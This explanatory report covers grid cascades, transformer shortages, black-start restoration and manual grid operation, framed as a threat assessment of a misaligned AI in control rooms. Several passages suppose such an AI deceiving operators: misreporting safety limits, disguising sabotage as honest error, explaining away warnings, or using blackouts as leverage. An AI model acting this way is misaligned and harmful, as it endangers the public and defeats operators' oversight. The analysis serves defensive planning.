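If *a* were 1 (an illustrative value), blackouts affecting more than 10 million people would be a tenth as common as those affecting more than 1 million. The larger blackouts would then do as much total harm over the years as the more frequent ones a tenth of their size.

A normal distribution suits totals made up of many small, independent effects, but the failures in a cascade depend on one another. Suppose each failure causes *m* further failures on average. The expected length of the whole chain is then

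**1 + m + m² + m³ + … = 1 / (1 − m)**

as long as *m* is below 1. The result is 2 failures if *m* is 0.5, 10 if it is 0.9 and 100 if it is 0.99. Most chains are still short, but a few become enormous. A heavily loaded grid has a higher *m*, because the surviving lines have less room for diverted power. Dobson and colleagues also built a more detailed model in which each failure adds load to the survivors. *Robustness of Power-law Behavior in Cascading Failure Models* (2016) explains that their model yields a power law only when the grid is near a critical level of loading.

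Researchers disagree about why real grids would be near that level. Carreras, Dobson and colleagues suggest that grids drift there by themselves, which is called self-organised criticality. In their account, growing demand and cost-cutting use up spare capacity until a blackout prompts companies to build more, so the grid stays near the critical point. If they are right, new capacity may make the grid safer only temporarily, because people gradually load it more heavily again. *Evolving Powergrids in Self-Organized Criticality* (2016) describes a simulated grid that behaves this way without special tuning, but *Scale-free cascading failures* (2024) finds too little statistical evidence that real grids do.

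*Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* (2020) instead attributes the power law in blackout sizes to city populations, which also follow a power law. When a cascade cuts off part of the grid, the size of the blackout depends mostly on the largest city inside that part. On this view, huge blackouts can occur whether or not the grid is near a critical point.

Even the power law is disputed. Some later studies found that blackouts tend to be either very small or large enough to take down much of the system, with few in between. Kornbluth, Cwilich and colleagues (2020), in *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid and the Motter and Lai model*, produced both patterns in simulations by changing how much overload lines tolerate and how overloaded lines fail. Real data may not settle the question soon, because very large blackouts are too rare to show the exact shape of the distribution.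 But none of the explanations makes a blackout's size depend simply on the size of the fault that starts it.

### What an AI could influence

In Ohio and Spain, the last minutes or seconds of the collapse were automatic, so people could affect the outcome mainly through the safety margin they kept beforehand and what they knew about it. An AI that schedules power stations, approves maintenance or sorts alarms would influence these earlier decisions.

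In the three-line example, an AI might report a secure limit of 1,200 MW instead of 1,000, by mistake or on purpose. Every line would still run at no more than 80 per cent of its rating, so nothing would go wrong until one failed. If each line failed once a year on average, the chance of a failure would be about 0.8 per cent on a given day and 95 per cent over a year. A misaligned AI that removed the safety margin could therefore make a blackout likely in the long run, but it could not choose when, and someone might recalculate the limit before a line failed. An AI with closed-loop authority could cause the first failure itself, though the command would probably leave a record.

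An AI's deliberately bad advice could pass for an honest error. The Spanish and French operators followed their protocol and solved the immediate problem, but their actions also helped raise the voltage. If an AI had recommended the same steps, investigators could not have told from the steps alone whether it intended harm.

An AI that hid a fault from its own operators would still have to deal with warnings from outside, because an AI in one control room does not control everyone's measurements. When FirstEnergy's alarms failed, its system kept sending accurate readings to AEP and MISO, and a power station and a tree-trimming crew also reported trouble. Yet FirstEnergy took more than an hour after AEP's first call to recognise the problem, because its operators trusted their screens more than the callers. An AI that could explain the calls away might prolong such a delay, and if AEP had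 relied on a copy of the same AI, it might not have called at all.

Relays are harder to mislead because they act on their own measurements, whatever the control-room operators believe. They can also stop a cascade at a boundary. The 2003 blackout affected only about 10 per cent of demand on the eastern grid, and in 2025 the rest of Europe was almost undisturbed once the lines to Spain had tripped. But relays mainly protect equipment, and in Spain they did so by disconnecting power plants that the grid needed.

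A cascade is also a poor way to extract a concession, because whoever starts it cannot control it. Its path depends on thousands of protective devices, the load on each line and small solar systems that operators cannot see. Even after ten months of investigation, ENTSO-E's panel could not say why 208 MW of small wind and solar plants cut their output or disconnected in the minute before the collapse. An AI with the same data could not reliably predict whether a fault would black out one town or half a continent, or whether its own data centres would lose power. It also could not stop the cascade if people gave in. It would have much more control over a blackout it imposed through ordinary dispatch orders, but operators would have more time to notice and reverse those orders. The lack of control would matter less to an AI that only wanted confusion, for example to distract people while it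 did something else.

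## Why can damaged grid equipment take years to replace?

During the blackouts in Ohio and Spain, protective devices switched off most equipment before it broke, so operators could restore supply within hours or days. If a blackout also destroyed large transformers, some areas might wait far longer for full supply, because utilities now usually wait two to four years for a new one.

### A machine for one place on the grid

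A typical large power station generates electricity at around 20 kilovolts. A transformer beside it raises this to several hundred kilovolts for the journey across country, and other transformers lower it again near the customers. Leaving out a constant for three-phase lines, two formulas explain why:

**power = voltage × current**

**heat lost in the wires = current² × resistance**

Power stations use transformers to raise the voltage because, at ten times the voltage, a line delivers the same power with a tenth of the current and loses a hundredth as much energy as heat. A station that loses its transformer is cut off from the transmission grid, even if its generators still work.

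Inside a transformer, copper coils surround a steel core. Alternating current in one coil repeatedly reverses the core's magnetism, which produces a voltage in the next coil. The ratio between the numbers of turns in the coils sets the ratio between their voltages. Ordinary steel would waste a lot of energy as heat, so manufacturers use grain-oriented electrical steel, whose crystals line up in one direction. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates in *Building the Future Transmission Grid* (2025) that this steel makes up more than 20 per cent of a large transformer's cost and that China produces about a third of the world's supply. *Innovation for the Transformer Supply Chain* (Pereira, 2026) describes American research on a replacement.

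Manufacturers design each large transformer for a particular site. According to the IEA, the design depends on the layout of the surrounding grid, the load and the space available. A factory needs drying ovens and a high-power test laboratory to build large transformers, so a maker of small ones can't easily switch to them.

Large transformers are also difficult to deliver. They weigh between 100 and 400 tons, according to the US Department of Energy, and the heaviest weigh about as much as a loaded jumbo jet. Some travel on special railway wagons, and North America had only about 30 of these when the department studied the problem in 2014. Roads and bridges on the last part of the route may need to be reinforced first.

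### The wait in 2025 and 2026

*24+ Month Lead Times* (Fayyaz, 2026) reports that buyers usually waited 7 to 14 months for a large power transformer before the pandemic, but now wait well over 24 months in most major markets and 36 to 48 months for some specialised units. In *Supply shortages and an inflexible market*, the consultancy Wood Mackenzie describes a similar increase, from about 50 weeks in 2021 to an average of 120 in 2024. Its survey for the second quarter of 2025, reported by Power Magazine, found waits of 128 weeks for power transformers and 144 weeks for the generator step-up transformers that connect power stations to the grid.

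The longest waits are around four years. The IEA found waits of that length in its 2024 industry survey, and pv magazine's *U.S. transformer market faces severe supply constraints* (2026) cites the same upper figure from the accounting firm PwC. The National Infrastructure Advisory Council gave a figure of 210 weeks in a June 2024 report to the US president, according to Global Transmission's *Focus on US grid reliability*.

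More recent figures suggest the shortage is easing. Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* gives lead times of more than 12 months for most power transformers and more than 24 for the largest. Rystad expects factories with a combined annual output of nearly 200 gigavolt-amperes to open in 2026. But new factories are also slow to build, partly because some of the machinery for making transformers takes two to four years to arrive, according to a Hitachi Energy executive in pv magazine's *Global energy transition hits a hardware bottleneck* (2026). Manufacturers are also wary of expanding for a boom that may not last, because they remember a decade of flat demand when some factories closed.

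Prices have risen too. The IEA found an increase of around 75 per cent since 2019, while the Congressional Research Service's *Electricity Distribution Transformers* cites official US data showing a rise of roughly 40 per cent between 2020 and 2024, after inflation. But money is hardly the obstacle in an emergency. Wood Mackenzie priced one mid-sized generator transformer at almost $3 million in 2024. At the $143 per person per day derived from GovAI's scenario, a one-day blackout affecting 21,000 people would cost about the same.

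Much of the wait is time spent in a queue. If a factory could design, build and deliver a transformer within 50 weeks in 2021, buyers in 2025 perhaps spent 78 of the 128 weeks waiting for a production slot or materials. A government could move a stricken utility to the front of the queue and might get it a new transformer in about a year. This would work for a few units, but less well for fifty, or if the factory were abroad and its own government wanted the same slots. The advisory council's report, *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers* (2024), calls American dependence on foreign-made large transformers a significant national security risk.

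Other heavy equipment has similar delays. Wood Mackenzie's *Making the connection* (2025) puts the wait for switchgear, the family of equipment that includes circuit breakers, at 44 weeks, though breakers for the highest voltages can take considerably longer. S&P Global reported in 2025 that some American buyers faced waits of up to seven years for gas turbines, where two or three had been usual. Even so, other power stations can usually make up for the loss of one turbine, and many faults need only new parts.

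### Has software ever destroyed such equipment?

In March 2007 Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, ran the Aurora test to find out whether commands alone could wreck a generator. Researchers sent harmful commands to the controls of a 2.25 MW diesel generator, which shuddered, gave off smoke and was unusable within minutes. CNN broadcast a video of the test that September, and NERC later asked North American utilities to report what they had done about the weakness.

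The test showed that software can do physical damage, but not how often an attacker could do this on a working grid, since the researchers had chosen the machine, understood it thoroughly and could send it any command. The generator was also tiny compared with those in a large power station, which produce several hundred megawatts each.

Stuxnet, a malicious program, damaged equipment in a working uranium enrichment plant in Iran. Security researchers discovered it in 2010, after it had been in the plant's controls for months or longer. It pushed centrifuges outside their safe operating range while showing the operators normal readings. The Institute for Science and International Security, a US research group, estimated that it may have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. Press reports attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, but neither country has officially acknowledged it.

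The false readings are the part of the Stuxnet attack more relevant to a misaligned AI in a control room. Iran's operators had every reason to look for a fault and still struggled to find one. But enrichment soon recovered, because the centrifuges were small, numerous and made in Iran, and so could be replaced quickly. Utilities don't keep spare transformers in such numbers.

Publicly known cases of this kind are rare. Germany's information security agency reported in 2014 that intruders had caused massive damage at a steel mill. The best-known cyberattacks on power grids, in Ukraine in 2015 and 2016, cut supply for about six hours and one hour respectively and destroyed no large transformers. Dragos, an industrial security company, concluded in 2019 that the second attack was probably meant to damage equipment as operators restored power, but that this part failed. So the transformers survived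 partly because of luck or the attackers' incompetence, and partly because such attacks face many obstacles.

Relays are the main obstacle to damaging equipment this way, because they act without a command from the control room. Transformers have further protection that responds to heat, gas or sudden pressure inside the tank, and large turbines have devices that stop them from spinning too fast. Some of these devices are mechanical and have no software to corrupt. When a serious internal fault trips a transformer, engineers normally inspect and test it before reconnecting it, which prevents a second, worse failure.

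But modern relays contain software, which protects equipment only as long as nobody tampers with it. If a utility also let its dispatch AI draft relay settings, the AI could influence both the commands and the relays that guard against bad commands. Even then, an AI trying to damage enough equipment to cause a long national blackout would face the coordination problem that GovAI describes.

### Could losing nine substations black out the United States?

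In March 2014, the Wall Street Journal reported on an unpublished study by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates the US transmission grid. FERC had used software to simulate the loss of important substations, and had found that losing nine of the country's 55,000 on a hot summer day could cause a coast-to-coast blackout. According to an internal memo the newspaper saw, destroying nine substations and a transformer factory would leave the whole US grid down for at least 18 months.

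People often repeat the claim without its conditions. The simulation assumed that the grid was under heavy strain and that all nine substations failed at about the same time. The memo's 18-month figure also depended on the loss of a factory. Knake's *A Cyberattack on the U.S. Power Grid* even refers to nine transformers instead of nine substations, although a large substation usually has several transformers.

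FERC's acting chair, Cheryl LaFleur, called the publication irresponsible because it might help attackers, a criticism more of the newspaper than of the study. David Ortiz, an Energy Department official who had been briefed on the study, told the Journal that grids are designed to be resilient and that attackers would have difficulty disabling many sites. He still thought the study was a useful start to a discussion of security.

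The claim contains two separate predictions. The first, that losing a few well-chosen substations could start an enormous cascade, is believable because the Ohio blackout started from much less. But that blackout stayed within one of the country's three main grids, and a national blackout would require all three to collapse. Without access to the study, outsiders can't check whether losing nine sites would be enough.

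The second prediction, that the whole country would stay dark for 18 months, is much harder to believe. A cascade switches off far more equipment than it destroys. Most of the other 55,000 substations would still work, and operators could use them to build a weaker grid around the lost ones. Knake expects a severe cyberattack to leave most places without power for days and some for up to several weeks. This estimate is also a judgement, but it fits the history of large blackouts better.

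### Spares, repairs and improvisation

In 2013, gunmen put 17 transformers out of action at a substation in California. The utility improvised by sending power around the site, avoided a major blackout and had the substation working again after 27 days. Recovery was that quick because most of the damage was repairable and the rest of the grid was intact.

Utilities also keep spares and share some of them. In 2006 the Edison Electric Institute, an American industry association, set up a programme whose members must sell spare transformers to one another after an attack. The original agreement took effect only if terrorists had destroyed or disabled a substation and the president had declared an emergency. Damage by a utility's own AI might not qualify, though members could presumably agree to help anyway.

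A spare transformer may not fit where it is needed, because it must suit the site's voltages and layout. It may also be in the wrong place. In *Electricity Grid* (2023), the US Government Accountability Office found that utilities regarded supply constraints as the most pressing obstacle to having enough large transformers, both in service and in reserve.

Engineers have designed emergency transformers that are easier to move. In 2012 a project backed by the US Department of Homeland Security took three of them from St Louis to Houston by road, then installed and energised them in less than six days. They were lighter than usual because each handled only one of the three phases of the current. The test shows that moving and connecting a high-voltage transformer can take days if someone has already built it, prepared the site and planned the route.

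Ukraine has had to improvise on a far larger scale. Russia began its mass strikes on the grid in October 2022 and destroyed or damaged many high-voltage transformers that winter. Repair crews used stocks from before the war, moved equipment from less important sites and patched up what they could. Ukraine also had its own large transformer manufacturer, and dozens of countries sent equipment. By April 2023, the country was exporting electricity again. Mild weather and a pause in the attacks helped, but most new transformers ordered in October would still have been waiting to be built.

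Incompatible equipment limited foreign help. Much of Ukraine's main grid runs at the Soviet-planned voltages of 330 or 750 kilovolts, while most of Europe uses 220 and 400. Lithuania could send a large transformer that fit because it also has a 330-kilovolt grid. Later strikes also destroyed power stations, which are harder to replace. The EU's response included dismantling an entire disused power plant in Lithuania and shipping it to Ukraine in pieces, which took most of a year. Russia also kept hitting repaired equipment, which helps explain why rationing has gone on for years.

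Improvisation can therefore shorten the wait from years to months for the most important sites, but it leaves the grid weaker and with fewer reserves. Ukraine had friendly neighbours with working grids and factories, and a country whose neighbours had lost equipment at the same time would have less to draw on.

### Lost control and lost equipment

When people lose control of a grid but its equipment survives, recovery usually takes hours or days. They need to find out what is wrong, shut out whoever is interfering and reconnect everything safely. In Ukraine in 2015, crews drove to the substations and restored power by hand, even though the attackers had ruined some of the small devices that linked those substations to the control room. Replacing these devices took months, but customers had electricity in the meantime.

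If several transformers were destroyed, most customers would still have power for most of the day. Suppose a region needs 10,000 MW and can bring in only 8,500 after the loss. It has to cut 15 per cent of its demand, so if the outages are shared equally, each customer goes without power for 3.6 hours a day. If spares then raise the limit to 9,500 MW, the daily outage falls to 1.2 hours. The last few transformers might take another two years to arrive, but by then the shortage may cause outages only on the hottest and coldest days.

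Destroying equipment is also an awkward way for an AI to gain leverage, because it cannot restore a ruined transformer. It could only promise not to ruin more, and the threat of further damage works only while it still has access to the equipment. People would have strong reason to cut off that access after the first loss.

A long shortage could still strengthen an AI that decided who received power. Rationing would last for months, and if the AI did it well, people might be reluctant to stop using it. But they would also have months to check its decisions or take over the task, and a simple schedule of rotating outages, like those Ukraine publishes, does not require an AI.

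## How is a grid restarted after a total blackout, and what does that depend on?

After a total blackout, operators have to rebuild the grid gradually, even if all its equipment survived, because most large power stations need electricity to start and usually get it from the grid. Operators begin with the few stations that can start alone and extend the grid outwards from them, a process called a black start. The time this takes largely determines how much harm an AI could do by causing a blackout. To produce the week without power in GovAI's $100 billion scenario, something would have to delay the restart for days.

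### Why most power stations cannot start alone

A steam power station has to run a lot of machinery before its turbine can turn. Pumps feed water into the boiler, fans blow air into the furnace, and other pumps supply the turbine's bearings with oil. Coal stations also have to grind their fuel. A large gas turbine needs a motor to spin it up before it can burn gas and keep itself turning. Most generators also need a current in the rotor to create a magnetic field.

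A black-start unit can start without power from the grid. FERC and NERC's *Blackstart and Next-Start Resource Availability in the Texas Interconnection* (2023) also applies the term to units that can keep running while disconnected from the rest of the grid. Hydropower suits the role well because falling water turns the turbine, so the plant needs only a battery or small diesel generator to open the gates and run the controls. Some gas turbines can also start without grid power by using a diesel engine.

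### Rebuilding the grid step by step

Once a black-start unit is running, operators use it to energise a route of lines to a larger power station. Engineers call this route a cranking path, and the first station on it a next-start unit. Operators isolate the path from the rest of the network so that the small unit doesn't have to supply anything else. They also have to watch the voltage, which can rise too high on a line with no customers, as it did on Spain's lightly loaded lines. Connecting a few customers to the path helps to limit the voltage.

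The larger station then starts, and the two units and their customers form a small separate grid called an island. At first, one generator usually controls the island's frequency alone, in what is called isochronous mode. After every change in demand, it adjusts its output until the frequency is back at exactly 50 or 60 Hz.

Operators reconnect customers in blocks, and each block has to be small compared with the generation already running. A common rule of thumb limits a block to 5 per cent of that generation. For an island with 200 MW running, this gives

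**largest block = 0.05 × 200 MW = 10 MW**

If operators connected 10 MW of load to a 50 Hz island with 200 MVA of generation and an inertia constant of 4 seconds, the frequency would at first fall by (10 × 50) / (2 × 4 × 200) = 0.31 Hz per second, which a governor can stop. If they connected 50 MW at once, the frequency would fall five times as fast and drop by half a hertz in about a third of a second. Relays might then cut the customers off again or disconnect the generator, and the operators would have to start over. On an intact grid with 50,000 MVA online, the same 50 MW would barely change the frequency.

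A 10 MW block may also cover a smaller district than it normally would, because customers draw more power than usual when their supply returns. Suppose a district has 2,000 electric heaters of 5 kilowatts each, and each normally runs half the time. Their thermostats switch on and off at different moments, so together they draw about 5 MW. After several hours without power, every room is cold, all 2,000 heaters run at once, and the district draws 10 MW. Engineers call this cold load pick-up. The operator in the example could therefore reconnect only a district that normally uses 5 MW. Demand falls over the following hours as the rooms warm up, and the generators have to reduce their output to match.

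Several islands usually grow at the same time. To join two of them, staff adjust one island until its voltage and frequency match the other's and the two alternating currents rise and fall together. Then they close the breaker between the islands. If they close it at the wrong moment, the sudden flow of power can trip both islands and strain the generators' shafts.

Joining islands, the separately restarted sections of the grid, speeds up the restart because operators can reconnect demand in larger blocks when more generation is running. With 2,000 MW running, they can reconnect 100 MW at a time. The early hours are slow and fragile because little generation is running, and most customers get their power back later.

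### Spain and Portugal, 28 and 29 April 2025

If a neighbouring grid is still working, operators can import power from it instead of using a black-start unit. Spain used black-start units and imported power at the same time. *Expert panel to investigate blackout in Portugal and Spain* (2025), from ACER, the European Union's agency for energy regulators, credits hydropower plants and the links to France and Morocco with helping to restore supply.

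The times below for the cross-border lines and the Portuguese power stations come from a timeline that ENTSO-E published in May 2025. The other times come from Power Peak Digest's *Spain-Portugal blackout 2025* (2025), which summarises ENTSO-E's factual report, and from the Spanish system operator Red Eléctrica (2025).

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:33 | The grids of Spain and Portugal collapse |
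| 12:44 | A first line from France is live again |
| 13:04 | The link from Morocco is live again |
| 15:30 | Eight black-start islands are running in Spain |
| 16:11 | A first black-start station in Portugal succeeds, after failed attempts |
| 17:26 | A second Portuguese station succeeds |
| 18:36 | A first line between Spain and Portugal is live again |
| 00:22 | Portugal's transmission grid is complete |
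| 04:00 | All substations on Spain's transmission grid have power |
| 07:00 | 99.95 per cent of Spanish demand is back |

Portugal had a much harder start than Spain. Its only land neighbour was Spain, which was also blacked out, so it depended on two stations of its own, a hydropower plant at Castelo de Bode and a gas plant near Porto. Both failed to start successfully at the first attempt. Portugal took more than three and a half hours to establish its first island, and another hour and a quarter to establish its second. Power from Spain then sped up the restoration. Portugal finished before Spain, less than six hours after the first line between the two countries came back. It also had much less to restore, since it had lost 5,900 MW of demand and Spain had lost 25,638 MW.

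Power Peak Digest mentions failures in Spain too: unsuccessful black-start attempts and lines that tripped repeatedly. Red Eléctrica's updates show supply returning first to parts of regions such as Galicia, the Basque Country and Andalusia, and about an hour later to parts of Madrid and Valencia.

Published figures for the length of the blackout differ partly because they measure different things. Spain's transmission grid was fully re-energised after about 15 and a half hours, but its substations still had to supply local networks, and nearly all demand was restored only after about 18 and a half hours. The UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) says the last supplies returned after around 17 hours.

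Most conditions favoured a quick restart. The collapse happened in mild weather and destroyed little equipment, Spain has plenty of hydropower, and operators could trust their control systems. If misaligned AIs had brought down the grids of France and Morocco at the same time, Spain would have had to begin without help from abroad, as Portugal did. Correlated defection would therefore lengthen a blackout as well as widen it. But Portugal got two islands of its grid running without that help, so losing every neighbour would slow a restart but not necessarily prevent it.

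The failed attempts also show that a unit designated for black start may not work when it is needed. Digital Substation reports that ENTSO-E's panel wants mandatory tests every three years and after significant changes to a station's voltage controls or protection.

### Texas, February 2021

Texas came close to needing a black start in far worse conditions. During a severe winter storm, power stations froze or ran short of gas just as demand for heating soared. According to FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), an average of 34,000 MW of generation, almost half of the grid's highest winter demand that year, was out of service for more than two days. Imports could have covered little of the shortage because the main Texas grid has only small links to its neighbours.

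In the early hours of 15 February, the frequency fell to 59.302 Hz. ERCOT, the Texas system operator, later told its board that the frequency had stayed below 59.4 Hz for 4 minutes and 23 seconds. After nine minutes below that level, relays could have started to disconnect more power stations to protect their turbines. The common conclusion that Texas was 4 minutes and 37 seconds from a total blackout is too exact, because automatic load shedding would have begun if the frequency had fallen another 0.002 Hz, to 59.3 Hz. That might have saved the grid, but it might also have failed, with so many power stations already in trouble.

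Operators prevented the collapse by ordering utilities to cut off customers. Together with much smaller cuts in neighbouring grids, the cuts in Texas reached 23,418 MW, the largest deliberate cut in US history. The law firm K&L Gates (2024) notes that more than 4.5 million homes lost power, some for days. A total blackout could, in the worst case, have left the Texas grid down for weeks, according to *Texas power grid too reliant on natural gas*, a news report on the later official study.

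That estimate is so long partly because the cold that might have caused the blackout was also disabling black-start units. Texas had 28 of them, all using natural gas as their main fuel. During the storm, 23 of them (82 per cent) had an outage or some other problem that limited them. These problems were spread over several days, so the figure doesn't show how many units would have failed at the moment of a collapse.

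FERC and NERC examined this weakness in their 2023 study, using information from nine electricity and gas organisations. They found that ERCOT had used simulations to check that it had enough black-start units, but that both those units and the next-start units relied heavily on gas. Gas companies need electricity to process gas and push it through pipelines, so after a total blackout each industry could need the other to restart first.

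FERC and NERC made several recommendations to break this circle:

- The two industries should write a joint restart plan that sets the order in which gas facilities and substations get power.
- Plans should include gas stored away from the power station.
- Units with oil as a backup fuel should prove that they can start on oil alone.
- Authorities should consider giving black-start and next-start units a higher priority when gas is scarce.
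- Operators should consider other sources, such as batteries and direct-current links to other grids.

All of this is voluntary. Texas RE's *Blackstart Capability Study* describes how reviewers extended the work to the rest of the country after another winter storm in December 2022. NERC's *Blackstart Resource Availability and Readiness in the Eastern and Western Interconnections* (2025) includes the Texas recommendations as an appendix.

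### What a restart can run out of

Besides fuel, a restart uses the charge in substation batteries, which power the relays, the motors that operate circuit breakers and the equipment that reports to the control room. FERC and NERC studied how utilities would restart without their control systems and found that these batteries typically last at least eight hours (FERC, 2017). Spain needed almost twice that long to energise its whole transmission grid, although most substations would have had power again well before then.

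Utilities can extend the eight hours. They can send staff to a substation to switch off whatever it doesn't need, and some companies have installed permanent generators at the substations on their cranking paths. But generators need refuelling, and one utility pointed out that a fuel depot must have backup power for its pumps and for the doors of the garage where it keeps its delivery trucks.

A restart depends on telecommunications because many people have to act in the right order. When operators reconnect a block of customers, the control room, the substation and the power station have to coordinate. The utilities in FERC's study expected a large blackout to overload ordinary mobile networks. They had their own radio networks and satellite phones, but worried that satellite capacity would also be short and that the delay on satellite calls would make conversations harder. Most preferred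 to own their communications equipment so they would not depend on an outside company in a crisis.

Staff can also run short. Field crews in the study normally work 12-hour shifts, with a limit of 16 hours in an emergency, and may have to reach their substations through streets without working traffic lights. One utility had arranged for helicopters. Substations often have a cot or two but little food or water, and nearby hotels may have no power either. All the utilities used specially trained people, such as protection engineers, to join islands together.

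Finally, operators need to know the state of the network, including which breakers are open, which equipment has failed and how much each power station can produce. Before the Ohio blackout, missing data on one line was enough to make the state estimator fail, even though the grid was still working. After a collapse, almost every breaker may be in an unusual position.

These shortages can make one another worse. If crews arrive late, the batteries run down, and once they are empty, operators in the control room can no longer monitor or control the substation, so they need even more crews. An AI that slowed a restart could therefore cause a longer delay than the hours it directly added. A company that has fuel and spare generators at the right substations has more time to deal with any delay, including one caused by an AI.

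### How fast should a restart be?

North American rules require restoration plans, training and tests, but set no deadline for restoring power to customers. In Great Britain, by contrast, the National Energy System Operator (NESO) must be able to restore 60 per cent of demand in every region within 24 hours and all demand within five days, according to its *Electricity System Restoration Standard*. NESO and the industry must be ready to do this by 31 December 2026.

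Great Britain has never had a total shutdown, so NESO can only use a model to estimate how long a restart would take. The standard is to restore 60 per cent of demand within 24 hours in each of seven regions. NESO's *2025/26 Electricity System Restoration Assurance Framework* (2024) gives a modelled average of 33.7 hours, as of December 2024, to restore 60 per cent of national demand, which is almost ten hours too slow. A national average of exactly 24 hours would still not be enough, because many simulated restarts would take longer and each region has to meet the standard separately.

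Of the 443 companies with duties under the standard, 61 had confirmed that they met all of them. Fewer than half met a requirement to be able to run essential equipment for 72 hours without outside power. NESO had signed new black-start contracts for some regions, but expected those for the South West and the Midlands to begin only in August 2027, eight months after the deadline. Until then, it will have to rely on existing arrangements there.

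To save time, NESO now intends to carry out several local restart plans at once, reconnect customers faster and have more power stations ready to start after the first ones. In a consultation on its *Assurance Framework 2026–27*, NESO asked the owners of transmission lines whether they could start at least two local plans in each region within two and a half hours.

Great Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, concludes in its *End-scheme assessment of NESO's BP3 performance* (2026), which covers the year to March 2026, that NESO gave the industry what it needs to meet the standard, though some of the work could have gone faster. According to NESO's *Incentives June 2026 (Q1) Report* (2026), work to demonstrate compliance is still in progress. NESO has also expanded its exercises from one simulation a year to a wider programme, involving about 120 of its own control engineers and more than 110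 from other companies. Preparation has clearly improved, but Ofgem judged what NESO had delivered, and no exercise can prove that 60 per cent of customers in every region would have power a day after a total blackout.

Even a restart that met the standard could be very costly. Suppose that 60 per cent of Great Britain's roughly 68 million people waited the full 24 hours for power and everyone else waited the full five days. That would be about 177 million person-days without power, or around $25 billion at GovAI's rate of $143 per person-day. More than three-quarters of the cost would fall on the people who waited five days, so the five-day target matters more than the 24-hour one for limiting what an AI could threaten. A real restart should cost less than this, since power would return gradually throughout the five days.

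### Restarting by telephone and paper

Operators might have to restart a grid whose control system they no longer trust, for instance because the AI that caused the blackout still has access to it. FERC studied a similar problem after the 2015 cyberattack in Ukraine, asking eight utilities how they would restart after a total blackout if SCADA and the energy management system were also unavailable. All eight said they could still carry out their restart plans, but more slowly.

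Restarting a grid normally involves software at almost every step, though much of that software runs at the power station or substation and does not depend on the control room.

| Step | Software normally involved | How the utilities would manage without the control room's systems |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the first unit | The power station's own controls | Plant staff start it after a call from the control room |
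| Energising lines | SCADA sends switching commands | Crews switch at the substation on spoken instructions |
| Reconnecting customers | SCADA shows the effect of each block | Crews and power stations report readings by voice |
| Holding frequency | The generator's own controls | Plant staff watch the frequency and report it |
| Joining islands | SCADA helps to monitor both sides | Trained staff do it at chosen substations |
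| Checking what another failure would do | State estimator and failure simulations | Engineers use separate models that need no live data |

The last of these checks matters little in the early hours, because utilities are following plans they have already studied to make sure that voltages and flows will stay within limits. It matters more as the grid grows and its behaviour becomes harder to predict.

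Utilities have simple ways of keeping track of the grid during a restart. In some control rooms, staff would mark each live line with coloured pins on a large paper diagram. In others, they would write down the readings that crews phone in, or enter them in a spreadsheet. Some utilities keep printed instructions at the substations on their restart routes, and crews at one utility always carry the procedures in their vehicles. At one company, if staff at the black-start station could not reach the control room, they would start the unit on their own but wait for permission before connecting it to the grid.

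The eight utilities expected a full restart after a widespread blackout to take more than a day even with working control systems, and longer without them, though none could say exactly how much longer. Spain restarted faster, but it had help from France within minutes. The eight were volunteers, and FERC had looked for organisations with a good reputation and experience of major emergencies, so other utilities may be less prepared. FERC recommended more training for a restart without SCADA.

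A control system that operators can't trust is harder to deal with than a broken one. Operators know that a blank screen is useless, but false readings may mislead them for hours, as silent alarms did in Ohio. A compromised system could also keep sending commands, so people would have to disconnect it from the equipment before they could treat it as merely broken. They would also have to decide what else to distrust. For example, some utilities planned to read voltages from digital relays at substations, but those readings would be doubtful if the AI also had access to the relays.

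An AI can't change printed plans during an emergency, but it could have introduced errors earlier if it helped write them and nobody checked its work. Utilities could guard against this by testing each plan in a separate model and practising it with the crews who would carry it out.

FERC's utilities also considered how to restore power if they didn't know whether a cyberattack was over. They might restore each area as a separate island and wait to join the islands until the risk had passed, so that a second collapse would black out only one of them. This would suit a grid threatened by an AI, but small islands have less inertia and fewer reserves, so customers might temporarily have less reliable power. If the digital controls of the generator that holds an island's frequency were compromised, the utilities would switch to another generator or, if they couldn't, start from another island.

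NESO is developing a Restoration Decision Support Tool, which uses data from the control room and the agreed restart plans to forecast conditions in each zone and suggest the best routes to energise next. It was due to be introduced in stages from October 2025. Engineers still make the decisions, and the agreed local plans exist independently of the tool. But NESO is counting on it to help meet the 24-hour target, so a restart without it would probably be slower.

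Great Britain also wants to start parts of the grid from small power stations on local networks, because the large fossil-fuel stations previously used for this are closing. NESO lacked enough information about these networks to do this safely and has been building data links to the companies that run them. A control engineer can direct one hydropower station by telephone, but coordinating many small generators within seconds takes automatic control. The new British rules include a technical standard for these control systems. As such schemes replace large black-start stations, restarting the grid by telephone and paper will become harder unless companies keep some stations that a few people can start and keep stable by themselves.

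## Could people run the grid by hand?

People could probably run a simplified grid by hand for days, and in some places for weeks. Relays and governors would keep working by themselves, so staff would have to take over only the work normally done by the control room's software.

Operators might not have to take over all of the automated work. If they switched off an AI that only gave advice, they could go back to the ordinary software they used before. They would have to run the grid entirely by hand only if they could no longer trust SCADA or the energy management system, for instance because the AI could send commands through those systems.

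### Trucks, telephones and wider margins

The North American Transmission Forum (NATF), an industry group, considered the loss of all control-room systems, including the backups, across several regions for several days. NATF's *Bulk Electric Systems Operations absent Energy Management System* (2017) calls the manual substitute for these systems a "spare tire". In a small survey, companies ranked 11 capabilities they would need. They put voice communication with other organisations first and voice communication with their own staff second, ahead of measuring frequency and controlling lines remotely.

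As in a restart without SCADA, people at substations would read the meters and operate the breakers on spoken instructions. Substation meters usually show current in amperes, while control rooms work in megawatts, so operators at the utilities FERC studied use tables to convert the readings:

**power (MVA) = √3 × voltage (kV) × current (A) ÷ 1,000**

A 110-kilovolt line with a current of 500 amperes carries about 95 MVA. Hundreds of these readings, taken at different times, give a much poorer picture of the grid than a state estimator. The utilities would therefore bring more people into the control room. Some would sort the readings, while others would keep the log and talk to neighbouring operators, so that the dispatcher could concentrate on the grid.

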